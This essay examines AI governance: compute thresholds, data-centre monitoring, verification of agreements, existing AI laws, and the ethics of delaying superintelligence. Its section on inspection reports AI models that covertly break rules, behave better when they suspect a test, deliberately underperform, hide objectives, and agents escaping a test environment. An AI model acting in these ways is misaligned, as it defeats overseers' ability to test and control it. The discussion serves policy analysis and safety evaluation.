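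Events also do less to explain what people asked for. A break-in is an obvious reason for better security or heavier fines, but only someone who thinks AI may soon improve itself faster than people can follow would see it as a reason to limit the speed of AI research. The Singularitarians spread that belief, though by 2026 engineers could see their own models writing code for the next ones, and some may have reached it on their own.

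Mainstream scientists had their own tradition of warnings. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Hinton and Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural networks, became prominent advocates of caution in 2023 after seeing what the new systems could do, and they brought far more scientific authority than Yudkowsky had. Other recent warnings barely mention extinction. CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026) describes a July statement by more than 200 economists, researchers, executives and Nobel laureates who worried about an economic upheaval larger and faster than the Industrial Revolution. It also mentions an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV.

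The European Commission based its 2021 draft of the AI Act largely on existing product-safety rules, with stricter duties for riskier uses. The draft said little about general-purpose systems. FLI campaigned to include them, and legislators added detailed duties for them after ChatGPT appeared. The Act therefore has at least three sources, and most of its text does not come from Bostrom's circle.

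### Did anyone copy Hibbard?

Hibbard's draft law of 2003 combined a compute threshold, chip controls, licences and international inspection. Versions of all four are now in laws or serious proposals. This makes the draft a good test of whether the early disputes influenced later AI governance, but the resemblance alone does not prove that they did.

Hibbard had opportunities to influence later AI governance advocacy, but his contact with people who went on to work on policy doesn't show that they adopted his policy. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute gave him a prize for the best paper on AGI safety at a conference in Oxford, which FHI followed with a conference of its own. The prize paper was about designing an AI's goals, not about law. The pause letter, whose proposals included having governments track large amounts of computing power, cites Bostrom in its notes but not Hibbard.

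Lawmakers also had other models. American rules had restricted computer exports by speed since before Hibbard wrote, and in 2002 the limit for many countries was 190 billion operations per second. Anyone who wanted a numerical limit on dangerous computers, including Hibbard, could have adapted that one. The newer practice of counting total operations in training followed research on how much computation AI systems used, including a 2018 analysis by Amodei and a colleague at OpenAI. Nuclear inspection, which Hughes and Hibbard both used as an example, was even more familiar.

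Today's thresholds would probably be much the same if Hibbard had never answered Yudkowsky's challenge. But it is doubtful that the Asilomar participants would have written a principle about existential risks without Bostrom's work on them.

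## Whether limits on AI can be written, checked and enforced

A limit on computation protects people only if dangerous AI needs a lot of it. Hibbard assumed in 2003 that dangerous AI would, while Yudkowsky expected faster chips to eventually let a lone hacker build it. Even if Hibbard was right, inspectors would have to recognise an unsafe system, and rival states would have to keep their promises. There is now some evidence on each point.

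### Large projects and hidden ones

The law professor Craig Lerner argued in *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018) that governments could hardly stop AI experiments, because individuals and small groups could conduct them "at low cost, under the radar". The leading projects are now large, expensive and conspicuous. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the computers at Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 could draw about 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

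Frontier AI data centers cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and that by May 2026 it was equivalent to 760,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Outsiders can estimate how much power an AI data center needs without inspecting it. Epoch AI starts with news reports, permits and company announcements, then studies satellite images. It often infers a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. If it knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the power each chip needs. Epoch AI says about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A government could get more accurate figures from the electricity company.

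Limited chip supply makes a secret rival to these sites even less likely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it still wouldn't reach half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-speed memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A secret Chinese project on the largest scale would therefore need many foreign chips, which the sellers can count. The sellers may still choose to supply them, and the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028.

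A chip's location also doesn't show what it is being used for. A single site can run many jobs for different customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers have to check who their customers are.

Medium-sized sites are a bigger problem because those below about 100 megawatts are harder to find. Epoch AI thinks it has found most of the largest sites, but it estimates that its data covers only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity. A 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 H100 chips, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server. At 40% of full speed, those chips would pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about four days. A site a tenth of that size would need 41 days, and its 7,000 chips would cost around $220 million at 2025 prices. That is far more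 than Lerner's individual could afford, but many companies and most governments could afford it.

DeepSeek-V3 shows what a project of that kind can do. Its developers reported training it on 2,048 chips in under two months, and it came close to the best general models available at its release. However, the final training run is only part of the cost of a model, and DeepSeek's parent company had already bought about 10,000 older Nvidia chips for research.

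DeepSeek also released the model as open-weight, meaning that anybody can download and run it, which gives small groups another way to get powerful AI. In October 2025 Epoch's researchers estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about three months on average. Adapting a downloaded model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The companies that train the best open models also use large clusters, so the short lag is weak evidence that small groups can create dangerous abilities by themselves. It is much better evidence that large developers can give them those abilities by publishing models. A limit on training would therefore also need a rule about publication.

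Lerner would be right about AI if a group with a few hundred chips, without building on a larger model or copying its answers, matched an ability the leading companies had only just reached. If new abilities keep appearing first in the biggest clusters, regulators can concentrate on those clusters until smaller groups catch up.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

The gap may not last long if training keeps getting more efficient. MIRI's draft agreement relies on an estimate of threefold a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two- to sixfold. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *k* a year, a thousandfold drop takes

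ln(1,000) ÷ ln(*k*) years.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time for a 1,000-fold drop | Operations needed in five years for what takes 10²⁵ today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 17 years | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2-fold | 10 years | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 4.1 × 10²² |
| 6-fold | 3.9 years | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then in a little over six years seven H100s could do in 41 days the job that now takes 7,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses this rate and adds that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Together these would cut the cost of a given ability almost fourfold every year. The paper concludes that monitoring has to cover a large share of the world's computing power from the start, or expand over time.

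The rate of efficiency gains is uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability and estimated somewhat higher gains than earlier studies had. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to expect slower progress for small projects. They started from an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of that period and surveyed the literature on others. At small scale, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

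Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain at large scale came from two changes that help more as computation grows. One was the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. They conclude that progress has favoured developers with the most computing power.

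This result helps the case for thresholds, but perhaps not by much. The models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million adjustable numbers, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. The result is therefore reassuring about someone with a single computer, but much less so about a hidden project with several thousand chips, which is large enough to get much of the benefit. The experiments also covered only a model's initial training, and a small developer can save far more by training on a larger model's answers.

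Training thresholds also ignore inference, the computation a system uses each time it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing threshold laws and found that none counts it. The sharpest criticism in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* comes from the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between computation and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects fixed thresholds to fail. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that the law cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and also models above perhaps 10²⁴ if their developers trained them to benefit from long thinking. This would close part of the gap, but regulators would have to judge how a developer trained its model as well as how much computation the training used.

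Over time, a fixed threshold covers models that are no longer among the leaders and misses dangerous ones. The computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so more and more models pass 10²⁵ even if they are well behind the leaders. The models just under the threshold also become more capable. A single threshold therefore cannot both cover only the leaders, which requires raising it about fivefold a year, and catch a particular dangerous ability, which requires lowering it two- to sixfold a year.

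A computation threshold is probably best used to decide whose models to examine, with any further requirements on a developer based on what the examination finds. Researchers could measure how long a given threshold stays useful by recording each year the least computation anyone has needed to reproduce a fixed ability.

### What an inspector can learn

Lawmakers favor computation as a basis for AI limits mainly because it is easy to measure. The alternatives are closer to what people care about but harder to check.

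| Kind of rule | What the inspector checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Whether the system has a required feature, such as an approved goal | The required feature may not make it safe |
| Computation | How many chips there are and how long they run | The count says nothing about whether a particular system is safe |
| Tested behaviour | What the system does in trials | It may behave differently elsewhere |

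Nobody yet knows which design to require, and this was the problem with Hibbard's happiness rule. Most recent proposals rely on tests of behaviour, which have several limitations.

One difficulty in checking limits on AI is statistical. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, an inspector can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million trials without a failure. A system that failed once in a million uses and answered a billion requests a day would fail about a thousand times daily. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they help someone make a biological weapon. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use.

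Tests are a less reliable guide to how an AI system will behave in use if the system can tell when it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training cut one model's covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and further experiments suggested that this awareness made them behave better, so some of the improvement may disappear outside the laboratory.

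Inspectors also have trouble finding abilities that a model hides. Later in 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute ran a game in which one team trained some models to do worse than they could, and a second team couldn't reliably identify them. A test can prove that a system has a dangerous ability, but a poor score may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to bring it out. Testing can also cause an accident, as when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026.

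The evidence on how much access matters is more encouraging. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that it had trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify the objective. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's inner workings and training data, while the team that failed could only send it questions. A law that lets inspectors inside a company is therefore likely to achieve more than one that only lets them use the public product, which makes the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised worth attention.

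Repeated games of this kind are the closest thing to a direct test of Yudkowsky's claim that officials could not recognise a safe AI. If inspectors keep finding planted faults as models become more capable, the inspection Hibbard proposed looks practical. If they find fewer, a licence based on inspection would give false assurance. Even consistent success would leave some doubt, because people can plant only the faults they have thought of.

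### Do states keep such agreements?

Past controls on dangerous technology differ greatly in how much an outsider could check.

| | What outsiders can see | Who inspects | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Reactors, enrichment plants, uranium and test explosions | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Its board has found six states in breach of their inspection agreements; one of them, North Korea, built a bomb |
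| Biological weapons | Very little, because ordinary laboratories use the same equipment | Nobody | The Soviet Union broke the ban on a huge scale; Iraq and South Africa also had secret programmes |
| Cloning of human babies | Little at the clinic, but a DNA test could confirm a cloned child | National authorities, where the law bans it | No confirmed case; a group called Clonaid claimed one in 2002 but produced no evidence |

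The six states were Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria, out of about 190 in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspection seems to have helped, since states cheated much more successfully on germ weapons, which nobody inspected. But the temptation to cheat also matters. The cloning bans have held with hardly any inspection, probably because few people want a cloned child and the procedure would be dangerous.

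AI combines the difficulties of these cases. It is at least as tempting as nuclear weapons, because it also makes money. Large training runs are visible, like enrichment plants, but research on better methods looks like ordinary office work and would be about as hard to inspect as biology. The nuclear record is therefore a fair guide to limits on large clusters, and the biological record is a fair guide to the limits on research that MIRI's draft agreement also requires.

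Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, reads the same history much more pessimistically. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he acknowledges that the world's nuclear arsenals fell from more than 63,000 weapons in the 1980s to under 14,000. But he points out that nobody can tell how much of the decline came from treaties and how much from the enormous cost of the weapons. He thinks cost will not restrain AI in the same way, because code has no physical form and researchers can work on ordinary consumer hardware.

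His claim was already doubtful for the most advanced systems when he wrote it, and it is more doubtful now that data centres cost tens of billions. It is still a good objection to controls on research, and it will get stronger every year as efficiency improves.

He also mentions that about 2.5 tons of uranium went missing from a site in Libya in early 2023, and asks how anyone could control algorithms if physical materials are so hard to control. The incident is at least as good evidence that controls can work. Inspectors knew how much uranium there should have been, noticed the loss and soon accounted for most of it, though no comparable inventory exists for AI chips.

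Thierer is more persuasive about which countries refuse to sign bans. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India, stayed out of the 1997 treaty against land mines. Several major military powers have also opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. The countries whose participation matters most are often those with the most to lose from a ban. Thierer also shares More's worry about unilateral disarmament. Governments were spending heavily to increase their computing power when he wrote his paper. Britain announced £900 million for a supercomputer and related research on the day the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause.

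The main reply is that an uncontrolled AI, unlike a land mine, threatens its owner too. This gives governments a reason to accept limits only if they believe it, and their speeches are poor evidence of what they believe. A small trial would be much better evidence. For example, the United States and China could each let the other's inspectors into a few declared data centres, and each could secretly run an undeclared training job to see whether the inspectors catch it. If either government refused to try even that, it would support Thierer. If both agreed and the inspectors caught most of the jobs, his case against inspecting data centres would be much weaker.

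### The AI laws already in force

Domestic law is easier to enforce than a treaty, because a government can fine or close a company on its own territory. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, a year after the AI Act's duties for new models took effect. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It has been able to issue fines for only a few months, which is too short a time to show whether it will use its powers against a large company.

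California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. A $10 billion data centre costs ten thousand times as much, so the threat to a company's reputation probably matters more than the fine. New York's law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but doesn't take effect until January 2027.

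The Californian law largely holds companies to standards they wrote themselves. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. If vague promises are harder to break, companies have a reason to make them. *Beyond Training* cites a similar complaint that Europe's AI Act leaves private companies to define critical risks.

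Independent audits would help, but the laws mostly don't require them. The vetoed SB 1047 would have, but under SB 53, developers only have to describe how far they used outside evaluators. The European code of practice calls for independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Like the White House accord, the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

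An auditor may also hesitate to fail a company that chooses and pays it. The clearest sign that these laws work would be a penalty for a serious violation that a company concealed and regulators discovered themselves. If every known case comes from a company's own report, a leak or an accident, the laws are mainly encouraging honest companies to keep records.

### Thierer and Lerner on global control

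Both men would object to a global AI authority even if it worked. Thierer argues that watching for dangerous research would require monitoring scientists everywhere, since good and bad uses of AI rest on the same science. Researchers who feared losing their trade secrets might abandon useful work, including work on safety. He doubts that the United Nations could run such a system, noting that North Korea became president of its disarmament conference in 2022. He prefers constant communication between governments, voluntary standards, and agreements among small groups of countries.

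Most of Thierer's objections here are to Bostrom's proposals for worldwide surveillance. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres would be far less intrusive, and two governments could do it without the United Nations. But this reply gets weaker with time. If a dangerous training run eventually needs only seven chips, inspectors would have to watch ordinary offices, and an agreement that began with data centres would become the kind of surveillance Thierer fears. A temporary limit is therefore much easier to defend against his objections than a permanent one.

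He does accept legal limits on AI in principle. In 2020 he wrote on the Technology Liberation Front blog that voluntary standards "simply will not cut it" in some cases, and that genuine existential threats would still need enforceable law. He disagrees with MIRI partly about whether superhuman AI is such a threat and partly about what can be enforced.

Lerner makes a more general case for leaving existential threats to separate nations. He fears that a single institution would settle on one theory and silence dissenters, and gives examples of confident experts who missed what was coming, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union. He wants many groups to try different solutions, and supports this with some arithmetic. If ten independent teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is

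1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

This is a good argument for having many teams work on AI safety, where one success can help everybody. For teams building a superhuman AI, the same calculation can be an argument against having many. If each of ten independent teams has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, and one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is also 65%. A treaty could limit large training runs while allowing any number of groups to do safety research.

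Lerner's remaining argument is that a global authority would be hard to hold accountable. Voters can remove a national government, but it is hard to say who would count as a voter for a global authority or how its officials could be removed. He warns that, with modern technology, it might become a tyranny. This objection is much stronger against a world government than against a treaty that elected governments negotiate and can leave. National accountability is also incomplete, because people in other countries have no vote on a risk that one country's AI companies impose on them.

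His favourite example of what accountable national governments can do is the Manhattan Project, which went from theory to a working bomb with "stunning speed". It is an odd example of accountability, because American voters and most members of Congress didn't know the project existed.

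## What delay costs and who should decide

Max More and MIRI would still disagree even if inspectors could find every secret training run and every government kept its promises. They would dispute how much delay is worth the harm it causes, and who has the right to impose a delay, or a risk, on everybody else.

### Counting people who might live later

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began with an extreme argument for speed. He supposed that people will one day settle other stars, and estimated how many possible lives are lost by delay. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. With 10¹⁰ people living around each, it would hold 10²³ people at a time, so each second of delay loses more than 10¹³ possible lives. If minds can run on computers, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives a second. A utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible would seem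 to have no better cause than speeding up technology.

Bostrom concluded that such a utilitarian should care about safety instead. Galaxies last billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause lasts years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, one per cent of it is ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of that length. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

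The conclusion depends on counting a life that never begins as a loss. The number of stars matters little, because a larger future increases the losses from delay and extinction together. *Astronomical waste*, a forum encyclopedia entry, points out that writers now mostly use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from never settling space, and seldom for the loss from settling it late.

### Counting people alive now

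Someone who counts only people now alive gets a very different answer. About 62 million people die each year, out of 8.2 billion. Assume that a successful superhuman AI would prevent every one of those deaths, and that a failed one would kill everybody. A year's delay then costs 62 million lives, and it breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by

62 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.76 percentage points.

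If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the figure falls to 0.076 points. Counting years of life instead of lives can also change the figure. Suppose the average person has 40 years left without AI, and AI would add ten years to every life. A year's delay would then make 62 million people lose ten years each, while extinction would take 50 years from each of 8.2 billion people.

| What AI would do, and what counts | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
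|---|---|
| Prevent all deaths; count lives | 0.76 points |
| Prevent a tenth of deaths; count lives | 0.076 points |
| Add ten years to every life; count years | 0.15 points |
| Give everyone 1,400 more years; count years | About 0.7 points |
| Make a billion-year future possible; count everyone who might live | 0.0000001 points |

The calculation also limits how long a delay can be worthwhile. Scher and colleagues cite a common estimate of around 10% for the chance that AI causes human extinction, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of when rival states would prefer a moratorium, uses 15%, based on expert surveys. At 0.76 points a year, eliminating a 10% risk would justify a delay of at most about 13 years, and eliminating a 15% risk would justify at most about 20. Justifying a halt of several decades, which MIRI thinks may be necessary, would require a higher estimate of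 the risk, a lower estimate of what AI can do for medicine, or some concern for people not yet born.

An average also hides large differences between people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, while an 85-year-old has about a 9% chance. If each cares only about surviving until AI can help, the 85-year-old should refuse a year's delay unless it cuts the risk of dying from AI by about nine percentage points. For the 20-year-old, a cut of about 0.07 points would be enough.

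### Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a utilitarian who counts only existing people would have to weigh the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age first, and so should put more emphasis on speed. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) develops that case at length and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

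His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without it. With it, he assumes, they would die only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

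which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence raised the 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%. He does not say that a 97% risk is acceptable, and the model leaves out the option of waiting.

His next model includes that option. Safety research cuts the risk by a constant proportion each year, and people keep dying in the meantime.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
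|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

It makes sense to launch early if safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and fairly early if the research is very fast, because it will soon be done.

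These waits depend heavily on the death rate. In the model, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than

*m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁,

where *p* is the current risk, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after it. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. The actual rate is 0.76%, because most people now alive are young and will die much later. With the actual rate, the wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year goes from eight months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since today's population will die faster as it ages, but even a rate of 1% gives nearly nine years. The correction matters less when safety research is fast. If the risk halves every year, the wait goes from 2.6 years to about 4.4.

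The best launch time in the model also depends on other assumptions. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years, because distant centuries of extra life no longer count for much. If life after superintelligence is also assumed to be twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch at once.

The paper's practical advice comes from a more elaborate version, in which researchers learn fastest when they have a finished AGI to study but haven't yet released it. Bostrom supposes that the risk then falls by 70% a year for about four months, by 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best plan is usually to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". MIRI would answer that a finished AGI may already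 be too dangerous to study. Much of the argument for hurrying through the earlier stage depends on the assumed burst of learning.

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could do harm. For example, it could come too early and discredit later pauses, or exempt the armed forces and so move AI research into secret military projects. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that a laboratory that stops still faces danger from the systems it already has, and if chips keep improving, it will have more computing power when it resumes. So a pause helps only if people learn enough during it to outweigh both.

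### Objections to leaving out the future

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his view of AI, was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that the paper measures only the length and pleasantness of existing lives, while he and many others also care about what happens after they die. He thinks Bostrom can disown the conclusion by saying he was only exploring one moral view, but is still responsible for choosing to publish that view first.

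A commenter on a forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a small chance of immortality. This is a good objection to using the view alone. If twenty generations had each accepted even a 10% risk, humanity's chance of surviving them all would have been about 12%. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as a complete ethics, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

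Another commenter cited a 2019 study by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues as evidence that most people don't give the far future much weight. Participants compared a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter of the British participants thought that going from 80% to extinction was worse than losing the first 80%. But when the researchers told another group that humanity would otherwise have a very long and good future, more than three-quarters thought so. The first result supports the commenter, but the second supports Häggström.

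Research could settle much of this dispute. Laboratories can measure how quickly safety methods improve, at least on the faults they know how to test for, and medical trials can show how many deaths AI prevents. If narrower AI cured ageing, waiting would do much less harm. But no experiment can show whether a person who is never born has lost anything. On the figures above, the answer changes the break-even point several million-fold, far more than any likely error in the death rate would.

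### Leaving it to the ablest researchers

People gain and lose differently from a delay, so it matters who decides. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. He concluded that better safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because these actors could respond by deploying AGI earlier.

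The Singularity Institute originally trusted the most capable researchers with the decision. Hibbard ended his draft law of May 2003 with a section called "The consent of the governed". He argued that people resist changes forced on them, and that anyone who wants a safe Singularity out of respect for humanity should also ask for its consent. This gave him a moral reason for public control, which he already wanted for safety.

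Yudkowsky had answered this kind of argument earlier that month. He noted that women and Black people could not vote in the United States at the start of the twentieth century, and thought that people in the future would almost certainly consider his own time barbaric too. He therefore argued that it would be unfair for any one person or civilisation to fix its morality in an AI for the next billion years, and that the AI should be able to improve morally, as people do. He said there would be "nothing to fight over" if its builders also used a method that represented everyone fairly.

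An electorate of 1900 would have chosen an AI's values badly, which is a strong argument against letting voters choose them once and for all. But people can also disagree about which method of choosing values is fair. Choosing a method means deciding how to combine incompatible wishes and how far to correct them for ignorance, and each answer favours somebody.

Yudkowsky's reply also deals only with an AI that works. The builders might fail, and everyone would share the consequences, so people have a stake in the decision to try, even if a successful AI would treat them perfectly fairly. Bostrom's surgery comparison has the same gap, because a patient consents to an operation on his own body, whereas building the AI could kill people who refused consent. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's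 population.

### Leaving it to markets

More prefers to let people decide separately. Customers choose what to buy, investors choose what to fund, and courts make companies pay for damage. Nobody has to persuade a majority, and a sick person who wants a new treatment doesn't need the consent of the healthy. Competition has also lowered prices. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 reported that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years.

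However, only customers get a say, and an uncontrolled AI would also kill people who had never bought anything. The market also has fewer independent decision makers than the number of AI products suggests. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had just over 60% of the world's cloud computing market in 2025, according to Synergy Research. In January 2025 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion and gained some rights of consultation and control, and that the developers had agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' computers.

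Fierce competition can exist alongside this kind of concentration, and the leading model still changes often. But competition over price and ability gives the public no control over how much danger the competitors accept. More's answer would be stronger if spending on safety grew as prices fell, and weaker if rivals cut safety work to keep up.

### Leaving it to elected governments

An elected government can act for people who buy nothing, but companies may capture it. American aviation regulators have failed in two ways that economists warn about, by shutting out new competitors and by relying too much on a company they oversaw. Between 1950 and 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications to start new scheduled airlines and approved none, which protected the existing ones. The Federal Aviation Administration, which took over the board's safety role, let Boeing's own employees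 do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

The direct evidence on AI is more limited. In a 2024 study by Kevin Wei and colleagues, 15 of 17 policy experts said AI companies gain influence by setting the agenda, and the experts worried mainly about weak rules or none. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation. Interviews and a single case can show how capture might happen, but not how often it does.

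The risk of regulatory capture is a better argument against some kinds of regulation than against regulation in general. Having a regulator that does whatever the companies want is no more dangerous than letting them decide, unless it falsely reassures the public or keeps out safer rivals. Licensing makes it especially easy for existing companies to keep out such rivals, because they can ask for conditions that newcomers can't afford to meet.

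Opinion surveys suggest that most Americans want rules but doubt that their government can make good ones.

| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024, published April 2025 | 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively; 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly |
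| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or none at all; 5% favoured fast, unregulated development |

The last of these needs some caution, because the institute was then campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. But Gallup's result supports the same conclusion. Together they are good evidence that the accelerationists don't represent American public opinion.

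They aren't evidence of informed consent or refusal, though. None of these questions asked how many deaths from disease people would accept for a given cut in the risk of extinction, and Schubert's experiment shows how much answers can change when people hear one more fact. A better survey would state the trade-off, let people hear both sides, and ask again. That could establish what a majority wants, but not that the majority is entitled to impose a fatal risk on the rest, or to make dying people wait for a treatment they would gladly try.

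### A world body and the fear of lasting tyranny

National elections leave out most of the people at risk. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, while China and India together have about 35%. Häggström's majority would therefore be very different from an American one, and no existing institution could seek it. In a spring 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The United States and China, which would run MIRI's proposed agreement, were thus less trusted than the European Union.

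A world body could represent everyone better, but a bad one would be very hard to escape. Bostrom warns that a strong system for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. A tightly enforced pause could also become permanent, since AI development would have nowhere to continue.

But Scher and colleagues have a point when they warn that the present course could also end in tyranny. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how people who want power could use AI to take and keep complete control of a country or a company. This risk could arise before the risk of an AI taking over by itself, because AI can help people who already have some power more easily than it can seize power from nothing. A later superintelligence might not restore the balance, since the same people would control it. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse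 an order, and AI could replace many of them.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that tyranny would also make other catastrophes more likely. Bostrom had justified worldwide surveillance partly on the grounds that a few people would destroy civilisation if they could. Ćirković replies that repression helps create such people. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. Even well-meant surveillance could radicalise people. A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens, but studies of radicalisation could test the claim.

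The possibility of lasting tyranny also changes the argument of *Astronomical Waste*. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would probably count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, even if humanity survived. On that view, enforcing a delay could do great harm, even though the delay itself would do almost none. If a global authority cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points but raised the risk of permanent tyranny by the same amount, someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad would see no net benefit.

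Neither figure is available. Historians can study how dictatorships have ended, but other states defeated many of them, and a world government would have no other states to defeat it. People can still judge some safeguards in advance, such as a fixed end date, courts that the authority doesn't appoint, and inspectors who may look only at computers.
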